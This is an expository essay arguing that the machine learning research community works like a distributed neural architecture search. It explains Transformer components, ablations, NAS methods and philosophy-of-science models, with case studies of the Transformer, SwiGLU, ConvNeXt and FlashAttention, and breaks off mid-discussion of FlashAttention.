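# The Machine Learning Research Community as a Distributed Architecture Search

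## Neural network architectures, ablations and automated architecture search

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its architecture specifies which operations the network applies to its input, in what order, and how they connect. People usually choose the architecture first, and training then sets the weights. Two networks of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ considerably in accuracy, speed and memory use if their architectures differ.

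Textbooks and surveys describe two ways of creating new architectures. Researchers design some by hand, and computer programs find others by trying many candidates and keeping the best. The automated approach took its present form around 2016.

### The parts of a Transformer

Nearly every large language model uses some version of the Transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in the 2017 base model). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers with the same internal structure.

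Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. From each token's vector it computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with the key of every token, number by number, and adds up the products, which gives one score per pair of tokens. A function known as softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. The token's new vector is the sum of all the values, each counted according to its share. For all tokens at once:

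Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables holding the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key. An architectural decision can be as small as dividing by √dₖ. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so long keys produce large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where training signals almost vanish, so they scaled the scores down. The base model runs eight of these computations, called "heads", in parallel, each with keys of 64 numbers.

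The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where x is the token's vector and the W's and b's are weights. This expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and reduces the result to 512 numbers.

The 2017 model also applies a residual connection and layer normalization around each attention and feed-forward layer. The residual connection adds the layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to supply a correction. Layer normalization then rescales the sum so that its numbers keep a standard average and spread. The full computation is LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where x is the input and Sublayer is the attention or feed-forward layer.

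Researchers can change any of these choices, for example by adding heads, widening the feed-forward layer or moving the normalization. It is very hard to tell from the equations whether the new variant is better, so they have to train it.

### Training, validation loss and random seeds

Training begins with random weights. The training program feeds in batches of text, measures how badly the network predicts each next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This error is called the loss, and for a language model it is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 5% every time would have a loss of about 3.0.

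A network can reach a low loss on its training text partly by memorizing it. Researchers therefore also measure the loss on text they never train on. This is called the validation loss, and lower is better. *LLMForge* (2026), a search for small language models that run on edge devices, trains on a public collection of educational web text and holds out part of it for validation.

The random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, complicates every comparison between architectures. It typically fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data, so two runs of the same architecture with different seeds will end with slightly different validation losses. An improvement smaller than this spread, called the noise floor, may be luck. Repeating runs costs money, so researchers limit how often they do it. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and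 Kim (2026) reported their main results on 17 tasks from one run each, with seed 42, and repeated six of the tasks with nine more seeds.

One variant, trained and scored once, makes one trial.

### How a researcher reads an ablation table

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a model to see what that part contributes. Researchers compare the variants with an existing design, called the baseline. The numbers in this table are invented, but the layout is typical. Suppose the baseline, trained with three seeds, reached 3.20, 3.21 and 3.22.

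| Variant | Weights (millions) | Validation loss, mean of three seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 120 | 3.21 | – |
| No layer normalization | 120 | 3.58 | +0.37 |
| One attention head instead of eight | 120 | 3.26 | +0.05 |
| Feed-forward layer half as wide | 93 | 3.29 | +0.08 |
| Smoother curve in place of max(0, ·) | 120 | 3.20 | −0.01 |
| New learned gate on the attention output | 127 | 3.17 | −0.04 |

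Removing layer normalization does by far the most damage, so it stays. Narrowing the feed-forward layer also hurts, but it removes 27 million weights, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the smaller size alone. The smoother curve's apparent gain of 0.01 is about as large as the baseline's variation between seeds, so it is best read as no effect.

The gate's gain of 0.04 falls outside the baseline's spread, but the gate also adds 7 million weights. To separate the two effects, a researcher would train an ordinary baseline with 127 million weights. If that baseline reached 3.18, most of the gain would have come from size.

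*LLMForge* compares its candidates with four published designs, including Pythia-160M and Qwen-0.5B. For a fair comparison, it trains these architectures from scratch with the same recipe as its candidates, rather than using the released models, which were trained on different data with different settings.

The 2017 Transformer paper includes a table of scores for the base model, eighteen variants of it and a much larger version. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, so higher is better. The base model scored 25.8, a version with one attention head 24.9, and a version with 32 heads 25.4. Vaswani and colleagues also replaced their formula for marking a token's position in the sentence with learned values. That version scored 25.7, which they called nearly identical. The table gives one score per row and no spread across random seeds, so a difference of 0.1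 doesn't show which version is better.

### Neural architecture search and its three parts

In neural architecture search (NAS), a program proposes variants of an architecture, trains and scores them, and decides which to keep. White, Safari and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to the late 1980s in their survey, *Neural Architecture Search*. NAS drew wide attention only with a paper by Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, whose experiments used 800 graphics processors for 28 days.

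The survey defines NAS as one problem nested inside another. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the weights ŵ(a) that minimize the training loss for an architecture a in the permitted set A. The outer problem is to find the a with the lowest validation loss, computed with the weights ŵ(a), within a fixed limit on time or computing power. NAS takes a lot of computation because in principle every step of the outer problem requires solving the inner one.

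Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) divided the method into three parts in an earlier survey, also titled *Neural Architecture Search*, and most later writers have used the same division.

The search space is the set of designs the search can propose, defined by the permitted operations and the ways to connect them. Many spaces cover only a small "cell", which a fixed outer skeleton repeats, much as the Transformer repeats its layer. NAS-Bench-101, a popular space for image classification, allows cells of seven nodes with three possible operations and contains 423,624 architectures. The NASNet space contains about 10³⁵. A small space full of hand-picked decisions makes good designs easy to find, but Elsken and colleagues warned that it also introduces a human bias that may exclude truly new designs.

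The search strategy decides which candidate to try next. Random search draws candidates from the space and has proved surprisingly hard to beat. Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning to train a second network that generated a description of each candidate piece by piece, with the candidate's validation accuracy as the reward. Other strategies evolve new candidates from good earlier ones, or make the choice between operations continuous so that the search can adjust it along with the weights.

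The last part is the method of scoring candidates, which the surveys call performance estimation. Training each candidate fully gives a reliable score but takes a lot of compute. Lilian Weng (2020), in an online overview also titled *Neural Architecture Search*, lists the usual ways to reduce it: using less data, making fewer passes over the data, scaling down the model, or predicting the result from the first part of the training run. A more radical method is to train a single large network that contains all the candidates as sub-networks, so that they share weights. This can cut compute a thousandfold, but the scores can be misleading. Weng reports that a candidate's accuracy inside the shared network can differ greatly from its accuracy after a little training of its own.

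### One loop of an evolutionary search

Weng also describes the steps of aging evolution, the strategy used to find the AmoebaNet family of image classifiers. A toy version, again with invented numbers, has a population of five scored designs. From oldest to newest, they are A (validation loss 3.18), B (3.24), C (3.21), D (3.27) and E (3.30).

The program draws three of the five at random, say B, C and E. C has the lowest loss of the three, so it becomes the parent. The program copies C and makes one random change, called a mutation, such as replacing one operation with another or rerouting a connection. It trains the copy, F, measures a validation loss of 3.19, and adds F to the population. Then it removes the oldest member, A, even though A has the lowest loss of all. The next loop starts from B, C, D, E and F.

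The program removes A from the population but keeps its score on file and can return to A at the end. Removing old designs keeps the search from settling too early on a few good ones. It also limits the effect of a lucky seed, because a design can influence later populations only through descendants that the program trains from scratch.

Real searches differ mainly in scale. Jeong and colleagues had a language model build the search space and used a population of 16 and at most 160 trials in the evolutionary phase. They gave each candidate 30% of its planned training, then trained the best eight in full and chose among them by validation score.

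An even simpler loop, now common, replaces random mutation with a language model. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), a coding agent makes one change to the training program, trains for five minutes, and keeps the change if the validation score improves or reverts it otherwise. One run includes about 100 such experiments.

### The usual contrast

NAS researchers expected the method to replace hand design. Elsken and colleagues called it a "logical next step" in 2018, and White and colleagues called it "inevitable" in 2023. Searched architectures had already beaten hand-designed ones in image classification and object detection. But Weng acknowledged in 2020 that human experts had designed most of the popular and successful architectures.

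That is still largely true of language models, at least those whose designs are public. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, Sebastian Raschka remarks on how structurally similar recent models remain to GPT-2 from 2019. Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has changed more than most, but someone who knows the 2017 design can still follow its structure. Most of its attention layers use a more efficient form called Kimi Delta Attention. Its feed-forward layers are banks of 896 small "expert" networks, of which 16 work at a time. Its residual connections draw selectively on earlier layers. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that this brings a small but consistent gain in validation loss for about 4% more training cost. The November successor, K3.1 Pro, kept the attention in 69 of the 93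 layers unchanged and gave the other 24 a sparse attention named after another company, DeepSeek.

Kimi's announcement, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026), refers to "our" Kimi Delta Attention and does not credit any automated search. It credits an early version of K3 with most of the late work on kernels, the low-level code that makes a design run fast on a chip.

Closed models are harder to judge. OpenAI did not disclose the architecture of GPT-5.6, as the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* noted. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, left Google to head architecture research at OpenAI, according to the Chinese technology report *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (字母榜, 2026).

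However, the contrast is weaker than it was two years ago. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-run search that produced 105 attention designs better than DeltaNet, a hand-designed baseline. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 11 language-model agents work on small candidates, then scaled up the best ones. At a billion weights, these outperformed Meta's Llama 3.2. Those are research-scale models, but search has also played a limited role in a larger released model. For *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026), a program set how much to trim each expert layer of an existing NVIDIA model and left the attention layers unchanged.

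Hand-designed architectures may also come from a search, in which thousands of researchers try variants and a few survive through publication and adoption. If so, human design and automated search are two forms of one process, though they are usually treated as separate. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) already blurs the distinction a little. It credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention, and Niki Parmar with building and evaluating "countless model variants". *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes the whole history of deep learning as largely "human-driven trial and error".

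## What it means to call a research community a search

To be informative, the claim that a research community is a search needs a definition of "search" that excludes some activities. "Trial and error" is too loose. It describes a cook adjusting a sauce and a locksmith trying ten keys as well as the program that bred AmoebaNet, so it is unsurprising that it also describes what machine learning researchers do.

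The philosopher David Hull (1988), in *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics*, considered theories that treat science as a kind of natural selection. He wanted a definition of selection broad enough to include biological evolution, the immune system and learning, but narrow enough to exclude a ball rolling down a slope.

### Four functions

A process is a search if it proposes variants, scores them, keeps some because of their scores, and builds its next variants on those.

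Building on earlier results lets progress accumulate. In *Universal Selection Theory*, Cziko gives the example of a thief guessing the four-digit code of a stolen bank card. There are 10,000 codes, and a wrong guess gives no hint about the next one. A farmer looking for the right amount of fertilizer is much better off, because each harvest shows whether to add more or less. Like the thief, random search over architectures picks each candidate without using earlier results. It performs only the first three functions, which makes it a borderline case.

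| Function | Neural architecture search | Research community | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | A program draws or mutates candidates from a search space | Researchers invent variants or borrow them | Nobody fixes the search space in advance |
| Score | The program trains each candidate and measures one quantity | Each group trains its own variants on tasks it has chosen | There is no shared objective |
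| Select | A rule keeps the best candidates until the budget runs out | Authors, reviewers and later users decide what to publish and adopt | There is no common budget |
| Build on | New candidates descend from kept ones, and a log holds every score | Researchers start from published designs | Most failures go unrecorded |

Some of these gaps don't stop the community from being a search. A NAS program with a faulty memory would waste trials repeating its failures, but it would still be a search. The missing budget also leads to waste, since two labs can unknowingly pay for the same trial and nobody decides when the field has tried enough variants of attention, but the variants still compete.

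The missing objective is a bigger problem, because selection needs comparable scores. One group wants accuracy and another wants speed on a phone. The measures also change over time. The Transformer's inventors compared translation scores, while designers of language models now mostly compare validation loss. Gabora (2013) raised a similar objection to selection theories of creativity, using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Each sketch changed the criteria for judging the next, so in Gabora's view the sketches never competed under the same criteria. Architectures are easier to compare than sketches, since a researcher can retrain an old design and score it by today's standard, but often nobody does.

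### Three claims of different strength

The weak claim is that researchers find architectures partly by trial and error. Lab records would count against it if they showed that most new designs went straight from an argument to one successful training run, with no discarded variants. The 2017 Transformer paper includes a table of eighteen variants, so such records are unlikely. The weak claim is not very informative because it is almost certainly true.

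The middle claim is that the number of trials and the selection among them explain the resulting designs better than individual researchers' insight does. This could easily be false. It would count against the claim if researchers could usually predict which of two variants would win before training either, or if a program making random changes, with the same options and as many trials as people had, came nowhere near the designs people found. In both cases, the designs would depend mostly on the choice of what to try. It would also count against the claim if a few individuals repeatedly produced successful designs from no more trials than their colleagues ran.

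The strong claim is that the community and an automated search are the same kind of process, and differ only in speed, scale and materials. This is the hardest of the three claims to test, since any two things are alike in some respect. A reasonable test is whether findings about one apply to the other. If automated searches improve less with each further trial, the field's progress per trial should slow similarly. If search programs that copy their best candidate too often stop improving, so should a field in which everybody copies the leading lab. It would count against the claim if people perform some function in a way no search program does, such as regularly rewriting the objective halfway through. Andrej Karpathy's aim of having AI agents emulate a whole research community would be easier to reach if the claim were true.

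The strong claim doesn't imply the middle one. If a search program uses a language model to propose its next change, its results may also come from a few good proposals rather than from many trials. People and programs would then be alike, but insight would explain most of the results in both.

### Grad student descent

Researchers have long joked that the community searches by "grad student descent". The engineer Mark Saroufim claimed in 2021 to have coined the phrase, but Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues had already used it in the subtitle of *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019). They call it a "cheesy pun" and credit nobody, so it may well be older.

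"Grad student descent" is a pun on gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights in training. Several graduate students are assigned to find an architecture. They start from a baseline or the best published design, measure its performance, and try modifications "without a sound hypothesis". When one helps a little, they continue in that direction until nothing nearby helps any more. At that point they often have a publishable result, and they then come up with an explanation for it.

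The students' method is closer to the mutation and selection of aging evolution than to gradient descent, the algorithm that the pun "graduate student descent" refers to. Gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight, but students have no such calculation for an architecture, so they have to change something and see what happens.

Gencoglu and colleagues object most to the explanation at the end. They use the term HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known", to describe presenting a hypothesis formed after the experiment as though it had come before. Readers then find it hard to tell why a method works, or whether it works for the stated reason. Unpublished failures make this worse. Authors fear that a negative result will devalue the positive one beside it, and journals prefer positive results. Other groups then rebuild methods that somebody has already found inferior.

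Under the proposed remedy, authors would submit a hypothesis and a plan for the experiments, run them only after acceptance, and publish the results whatever they were. Gencoglu and colleagues concede that there may be too few good reviewers to do this everywhere. The field would still be a search, but its record would be closer to the log that a NAS program keeps.

The paper is presented as a discussion among insiders, and it doesn't count how many architectures came about in this way. It is good testimony for the weak claim, which hardly needed it, but the middle claim needs numbers. The paper also doesn't present automation as a cure for the problem. It cites studies in which NAS strategies did no better than random search, and it raises the concern that automated methods with many parts and few ablations invite the same invented explanations.

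### Clune's manual path

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) distinguishes much more sharply between human and automated design. On what Clune calls the manual path to general AI, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and somebody later combines them into a working whole. Clune observes that most machine learning papers introduce or refine a single block, such as an attention mechanism, a normalization scheme or an activation function. The alternative is an "AI-generating algorithm", which would learn the architecture, the learning method and the training environments by itself.

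Clune thought the AI-generating algorithm was more likely to produce general AI first, though with high uncertainty. His main argument came from the history of computer vision, where researchers first programmed whole systems by hand, then designed only the features and let the computer learn how to use them, and from about 2012 let it learn everything. Each step worked better than the last. Clune expected architectures to go the same way, and pointed out that evolution, a "remarkably unintelligent algorithm", had already produced the human mind.

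However, Clune's contrast is about who does the searching. Clune asks, for example, how long it will take on the manual path to find the right variant of each building block, which is a question about the length of a search.

Clune also describes how the community differs from a NAS program, which scores whole architectures. Researchers mostly score one part at a time, each group against its own baseline, although a part may work well with some neighbours and badly with others. Clune adds that academic science rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year, which leaves little room for the huge job of combining the parts. Companies that build large models now do some of this work, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

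### Blind variation and selective retention

The theory that knowledge grows by trial and selection is much older than deep learning. The psychologist Donald Campbell gave its best-known version in 1960, calling it "blind variation and selective retention". Variation is blind, roughly, when nobody can know beforehand which variants will succeed. Cziko quotes Campbell's boldest statement, that such a process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell present variation and selection as the best form of explanation for cases of fit, where one thing suits another as a key fits a lock.

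The obvious objection is that experts don't guess blindly. An example from Cziko could support this objection. A locksmith can push a blank key into a lock and use the marks the lock leaves on the brass to cut a key that fits, without trying out a pile of keys. A researcher who derives a design from the mathematics of the problem seems to be doing something similar.

Defenders of Campbell reply that the locksmith's method, like any expert's hunch, comes from earlier trials. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica, an online encyclopedia of systems theory, states that people expect certain things to work because they remember what worked before. This may be true, but if every insight counts as a stored trial, no fact about any architecture could show that insight mattered more than trials. The middle claim is worth testing only if the count is limited to trials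 of the design in question and its close predecessors.

A search doesn't have to be blind. Principia Cybernetica's *The trial-and-error method* drops the word because people solving problems often make informed choices. The four functions don't require blindness either, since a search with well-informed proposals can still need to score and select them.

Hull extended the theory from individual minds to science as a social institution. In his account, scientists copy ideas through papers, lectures and conversations, and test them against the world. Those tests cause some ideas to spread and others to die out. This causal requirement excludes drift, in which something becomes common by chance. If an activation function spread only because it happened to be in the code that everybody copied, that would be drift, and it would be a mistake to call the function the winner of a search.

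Hull's account also suggests how a search could work without a shared objective. Scientists want their colleagues to use their ideas and credit them. To win support for a new idea, they have to show that it rests on earlier work, which means citing that work and giving up some claim to originality. Publishing faulty results harms everyone who relies on them, and colleagues punish it severely. So people who pursue their own careers mostly serve the field as well. But Hull remarks that scientists tend to test findings that threaten their own research and to accept findings that support it without testing them.

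A later essay, *Evolutionary epistemology, social epistemology, and the demic structure of science* (2000), argues that this social account explains a good deal even without the theory of selection. Similarly, rivalry, credit and citation might explain much of how the machine learning community behaves, whether or not they make it good at finding architectures.

Hull's critics said that science can't be like evolution, because scientists try to solve problems and mutations don't. Hull replied that plant breeders also choose on purpose, and Darwin based the case for natural selection on what breeders do. More provocatively, he argued that nearly all scientists try to solve problems and very few succeed, so if they stopped trying, the drop in successes would be hard to notice. That is surely too strong for architecture research, where a random change to a working model usually does nothing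 or makes it worse. But it can be tested by comparing hit rates, the share of trials that yield a real improvement. If Hull is right, researchers' deliberate changes should succeed hardly more often than random ones.

### Scientists on a landscape

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates a research community as a search over a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square represents one approach to a research topic, which is a particular choice of questions, instruments, methods and background theories. The square's height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. The grid is flat except for two hills. Simulated scientists start on the flat part and can see only the squares they have visited and the marks that others have left nearby, which represent publications.

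Weisberg and Muldoon compared three rules for moving. "Controls" ignore everybody else and climb if they can. "Followers" prefer squares others have visited, and "mavericks" prefer squares nobody has. Mavericks did far better than the other two groups. 400 mavericks visited 90% of the important squares within 200 rounds, while 400 followers covered only 17% after 1,000. When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks to the 400 followers, coverage rose to 28%, and they concluded that mavericks stimulate followers to explore.

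Much of this conclusion came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, read the original code. On flat ground the controls stood still 98% of the time, which the published rule didn't call for. The followers' code used "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than", so a lone follower stepped back and forth between two squares forever. The table shows how often ten simulated scientists found both peaks, and the average number of rounds they needed when they did.

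| Rule | Weisberg and Muldoon | Alexander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95%, 6,075 rounds | 100%, 107 rounds |
| Followers | 0% | 79%, 123 rounds |
| Mavericks | 99%, 80 rounds | 75%, 121 rounds |

The mavericks' figures also changed, although Alexander and colleagues report no error in the mavericks' rule. When they counted the two groups separately in mixed populations, the stimulating effect disappeared. A hundred followers explored 23% of the important squares alone and 21% with fifty mavericks among them.

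They then tried a more complicated landscape, which resembles architecture design more closely. Each simulated scientist holds a string of yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on several of the others. In every round the scientist flips one choice, keeps the change if the total improves, and reverses it otherwise. The coding agent in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* follows the same loop. Some of the simulated communities also shared their results, so that everybody copied a change that had helped one member. Copying helped greatly if the values of neighbouring choices were related in an orderly way. In one setting with 96 choices, it cut the average time from 998 rounds to 278. If the values were random, copying made practically no difference, because a change that improves one combination may not improve another.

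The value of reading other people's papers depends on how strongly the parts of an architecture interact, which is the difficulty Clune raised about building blocks. Alexander and colleagues doubt that scientists can know the shape of the landscape they are searching. Architecture researchers are slightly better off, at least in small spaces like NAS-Bench-101, where a program can train every design. But nobody knows the shape of the landscape for all possible language models.

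These simulations even include a crude version of insight. Alexander and colleagues gave some of their simulated scientists, once on a hill, a 1.5% or 3% chance per round of guessing the direction of the peak. In large populations these scientists beat the mavericks, but they also followed different rules about keeping their distance from one another. The table of results includes no run without the guesses, so it doesn't show how much the guesses helped.

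Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, built another landscape model in which a mixture of explorers and followers does help, with one restriction. The results depend so much on the modelling choices that we can't use the simulations to judge how well the machine learning community searches. They do show that a community can perform all four functions without a manager, and that it can perform them badly. The original model also assumed that everybody agrees on which results are important, that research costs nothing, and that every visit to a square gives a correct reading.

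### Two imagined cases

A theorist who derives a new architecture from first principles, trains it once and finds that it works has not conducted a search, because there was only one proposal and one score, with nothing to select from and no next round. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, describes an idea by how likely its creator was to think of it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the creator knew about its usefulness beforehand. One trial was enough for the theorist because they already knew a lot about how useful the design would be.

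The theorist may have rejected fifty ideas on paper first. Campbell would have called that variation and selection too, carried out in thought. But the theorist trained no models to test those ideas, so they don't count as trials, and rejecting them took almost no resources.

Suppose a thousand labs each make one random change to the same baseline and train the result. If they only report their scores, they have carried out a survey. Once the field adopts the best variant and starts the next thousand changes from it, the field has completed one loop of an evolutionary search with a very large population, even though no single lab did anything clever or ran a search on its own.

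In a mixed case, a thousand theorists could each derive one design, and the field could keep the few that work and derive further designs from them. That community would perform all four functions, even though no single member would. Insight may still explain most of its success, so a community can be a search even if the middle claim is false.

A search guided by better insight needs fewer trials. Suppose one random change in 500 is a real improvement. A thousand independent random changes then have about an 86% chance of including at least one improvement, since 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.86. A theorist whose derivations work one time in five reaches about the same chance with nine designs, since 1 − (4/5)⁹ is about 0.87. Either route can lead to the same architecture, so finding out which one the field took requires knowing the number of trials and the hit rate, and both depend on counting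 the failures.

Published papers seldom give that count. If the winning lab among the thousand didn't get its score just due to a lucky seed, it can write up its random change with a theoretical motivation it thought of afterwards. A reader would see one design, one argument and one good result, as in the theorist's paper, because nobody published the 999 other runs that distinguish the two cases.

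## Where new designs come from: insight, borrowing and trial

The main objection to the middle claim is that good designs come from understanding. On this view, a researcher who knows why a network is slow or inaccurate can fix the cause, and the variants that other people tried and dropped explain very little. Most papers give reasons for a design, and some include enough experiments to show which decisions followed from those reasons. Four designs from 2017 to 2022 are unusually well documented.

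### Reasons for attention, trials for its details

Before the Transformer, the leading translation models were recurrent: they read a sentence one token at a time and carried the result of each step into the next. Vaswani and colleagues argued for using attention instead by comparing types of layer on three measures: the amount of computation, the number of steps that have to happen one after another, and the distance a signal travels between two far-apart tokens. A longer path makes it harder for a network to learn how the two tokens are related.

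Researchers can work out some differences between attention and recurrent layers from the equations, without training a model. For a sentence of n tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers, attention needs on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer needs on the order of nd². With 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, that is about 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for the recurrent layer. The recurrent layer also has to take 50 steps in sequence, whereas attention compares all pairs of tokens at once and connects any two directly.

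But the same argument doesn't show that the translations will be good, because a layer that averaged all the tokens would also be fast and connect every token to every other. The evidence for quality came from the trained models. The larger one scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the best earlier systems. None of the eighteen variants in the paper's table restores recurrence, so the case for dropping it rests on a comparison with other groups' systems, which also differed in many other ways.

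Much of the rest of the Transformer's design was borrowed. Earlier translation models had used attention alongside recurrence, and residual connections came from image recognition. Another group had found that unscaled dot products did worse than a different scoring function when keys had many dimensions. Vaswani and colleagues guessed at the cause and divided by √dₖ to correct it.

"Attention Is All You Need" describes a model that uses sine and cosine waves to mark each token's position. The researchers chose waves because the values for a position k steps further on are a linear function of the current ones, which they hoped would help the model attend to relative positions. Learned values scored practically the same. The researchers kept the waves because these might cope with longer sentences than any in training, though the paper's table of results doesn't test this. They gave no similar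 argument for the number of attention heads. Eight and sixteen heads both scored 25.8 BLEU, and four scored 25.5.

So the central idea came from reasoning about computation, while training decided whether it worked and set most of the details.

### A gain without an explanation

Noam Shazeer, who had proposed multi-head attention for the 2017 model, later changed its feed-forward layer with much less theory. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first half of the layer with a gated linear unit. Yann Dauphin and colleagues had introduced this unit in 2016 for language models built from convolutions. It computes two sets of numbers from the same input and multiplies them together, so that one set controls how much of the other gets through. The best-known version is called SwiGLU:

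FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

W, V and W₂ are weights, ⊗ multiplies number by number, and Swish is a smooth relative of max(0, ·).

The gate needs a third table of weights, so Shazeer narrowed the layer from 3,072 numbers to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. Both versions had about 4.7 million weights. The experiment compared the usual layer with two smoother curves and five kinds of gate. After full training, the usual layer had a loss of 1.677. The smoother curves without a gate had looked slightly better early on but finished slightly worse, at 1.679 and 1.683. All five gates did better, with losses from 1.633 to 1.663. Shazeer trained each full-length model only once, but the gains from the gates are larger than the standard deviations across four shorter runs of each design, which were between 0.003 and 0.010.

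In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer offers no explanation for why gates help and attributes their success to "divine benevolence". Gated layers beat the plain Transformer again in a retest, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), so the first result was not due to a lucky random seed, although Shazeer also co-authored the retest. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still called the theoretical reasons poorly understood and proposed one based on how gates affect training.

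The proposals weren't random, although this looks like the purest case of trial among the four. Gates had worked in other networks since the 1990s, and all five proposals succeeded here. Those successes aren't independent, because they all depend on one borrowed idea. Still, knowing from experience that something tends to work saves trials just as a theory would, even if the researcher doesn't know why it works.

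### A search over borrowed parts

By 2020 Transformers had also moved into image recognition, where they soon overtook convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The usual explanation was that attention is better than convolution. Liu, Mao and colleagues tested this in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) by changing ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, step by step to resemble a Transformer called Swin, without adding attention. They called the result ConvNeXt.

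The table shows the accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after each step. The figures are means over three random seeds, except those for the original ResNet-50 and Swin. A channel is one of the parallel grids of numbers that the network uses to describe an image.

| Step | Accuracy (%) | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 4.09 |
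| Modern training recipe | 78.82 | 4.09 |
| Different distribution of layers | 79.36 | 4.53 |
| Cut the image into patches first | 79.51 | 4.42 |
| Filter each channel separately | 78.28 | 2.35 |
| Widen the network | 80.50 | 5.27 |
| Make each block widest in the middle | 80.64 | 4.64 |
| Move the filter to the start of the block | 79.92 | 4.07 |
| Enlarge the filter from 3×3 to 7×7 | 80.57 | 4.15 |
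| Smoother activation function | 80.62 | 4.15 |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.27 | 4.15 |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.41 | 4.15 |
| Layer normalization | 81.47 | 4.46 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the image | 81.97 | 4.49 |
| *Swin, for comparison* | 81.30 | 4.50 |

The largest single gain came from the training recipe, which isn't part of the architecture at all. It supplied 2.7 of the 5.8 points.

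Liu and colleagues kept two changes that lowered the network's accuracy. The first, filtering each channel separately, reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point but nearly halved the computation, which allowed them to widen the network. A program that reverts every change that fails to improve the score, like the coding agent that searched for molecular Transformers, would have discarded this change. The researchers kept it because ResNeXt, an earlier convolutional design, had made the same tradeoff. The benefit of the second change, moving the filter, was less clear. After they also enlarged the filter, accuracy was 80.57%, slightly below the 80.64% before the move, but the network used about a tenth less computation.

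Some changes survived without any measurable benefit. The smoother activation function raised accuracy by 0.05 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.14 between seeds. Liu and colleagues reported the accuracy as unchanged and kept the function in the design. On Hull's account, keeping such a change is closer to drift than to selection.

The researchers also revised parts of the plan after seeing training results. Filters larger than 7×7 brought no further gain. Separate layers for shrinking the image made training fail until they added more normalization. Layer normalization had given poor results in the original ResNet, but it helped a little after the other changes, so its value depended on the rest of the design.

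Liu and colleagues state that they adapted all these choices from vision Transformers. Researchers had also already studied each one separately in convolutional networks. What was new was combining them, which is the job Clune thought academic science leaves undone. ConvNeXt beat Swin at this size and roughly matched it at a larger one (83.6% against 83.5%). Much of the Transformer's lead in image classification therefore seems to have come from the recipe and the small decisions around attention. If so, the original reasons for using attention explain less of its success in this field than people assumed.

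### A design that needed no accuracy trials

FlashAttention is the best example of a design that came from insight. Attention compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times the work. Researchers had published many approximate versions that skip some of this work. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *FlashAttention* that many of these versions did less arithmetic but ran no faster, and that few people used them.

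They argued that these designs had optimized the wrong quantity. A graphics processor has a large, slow main memory and a tiny, fast memory on the chip. On the A100, a common model at the time, the fast memory moves data roughly ten times as quickly. Standard attention writes its whole table of scores to the slow memory and reads it back. With 1,024 tokens, the table has over a million scores per head. Moving these scores takes most of the running time.

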